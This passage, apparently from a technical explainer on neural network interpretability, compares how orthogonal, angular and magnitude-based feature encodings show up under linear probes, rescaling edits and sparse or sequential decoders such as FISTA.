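| Turn on more features | The probe's error stays the same | The squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features | The error depends on which features are on, and larger ones on the same line disrupt smaller ones |
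| Test unseen combinations | A linear probe still works | A linear probe fails on combinations whose overlaps add up, but a sparse decoder can succeed | A linear probe misreads the smaller features, but a sequential decoder can succeed |
| Rescale one feature | Only that feature's strength changes | Other readings also shift slightly | A decoder may report a different feature |
| Use a more powerful decoder | Little improvement | A threshold or sparse search helps | Reading and subtracting one feature at a time helps most |

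A probe's error can stay flat as the number of active features grows even if the feature directions overlap, because fitted probes can cancel the interference between any linearly independent directions. The error can also rise when the directions are orthogonal. Texts with more active features tend to be longer and more complicated, and the part of the activations that the listed features don't explain may grow too.

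A probe's success on unseen combinations of features is informative if those combinations break the correlations in the training data. Failure is ambiguous because a shortcut in the training data can make a probe fail on any of the three encodings.

Rescaling one feature's contribution to the activations can help show whether features are stored by direction or by magnitude, but a linear probe alone can't tell the two apart. Adding $\delta w_i$ to the activations, where $w_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, changes the reading of any linear probe $b$ by $\delta\,(b \cdot w_i)$, which is proportional to $\delta$ in every encoding. The researcher therefore has to check the output of a nonlinear decoder or of the network itself. In the code $h = 2f_1 + f_2$, doubling the contribution of $f_2$ when only $f_2$ is on raises $h$ from 1 to 2, which the decoder reads as $f_1$ on and $f_2$ off. In an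 orthogonal or angular encoding, the same edit makes $f_2$ stronger.

The check requires a good estimate of $w_i$, not just a probe. In most language models, the rescaling between layers also weakens all the other features when one is made much stronger. An abrupt change in the output doesn't prove a magnitude encoding, because later layers may apply their own thresholds.

A more powerful decoder can beat a linear probe even on an orthogonal encoding, since rounding the readings of on/off features removes noise. A sequential decoder can also beat the probe on an angular encoding, where it works as matching pursuit. To tell an angular encoding from one that stores features by magnitude, a researcher can add a decoder that revises all the intensities together, such as FISTA. This decoder should do about as well as the sequential one when the directions are nearly orthogonal and few features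 are active. If several features share a direction, it cannot use sparsity to separate them, because the sparsest explanation of a point on a line always uses just one feature. A sequential decoder can still separate them if it uses the right scales and allows only the values that each feature can take. If it fails, the researcher may have guessed the wrong scales or the wrong order.
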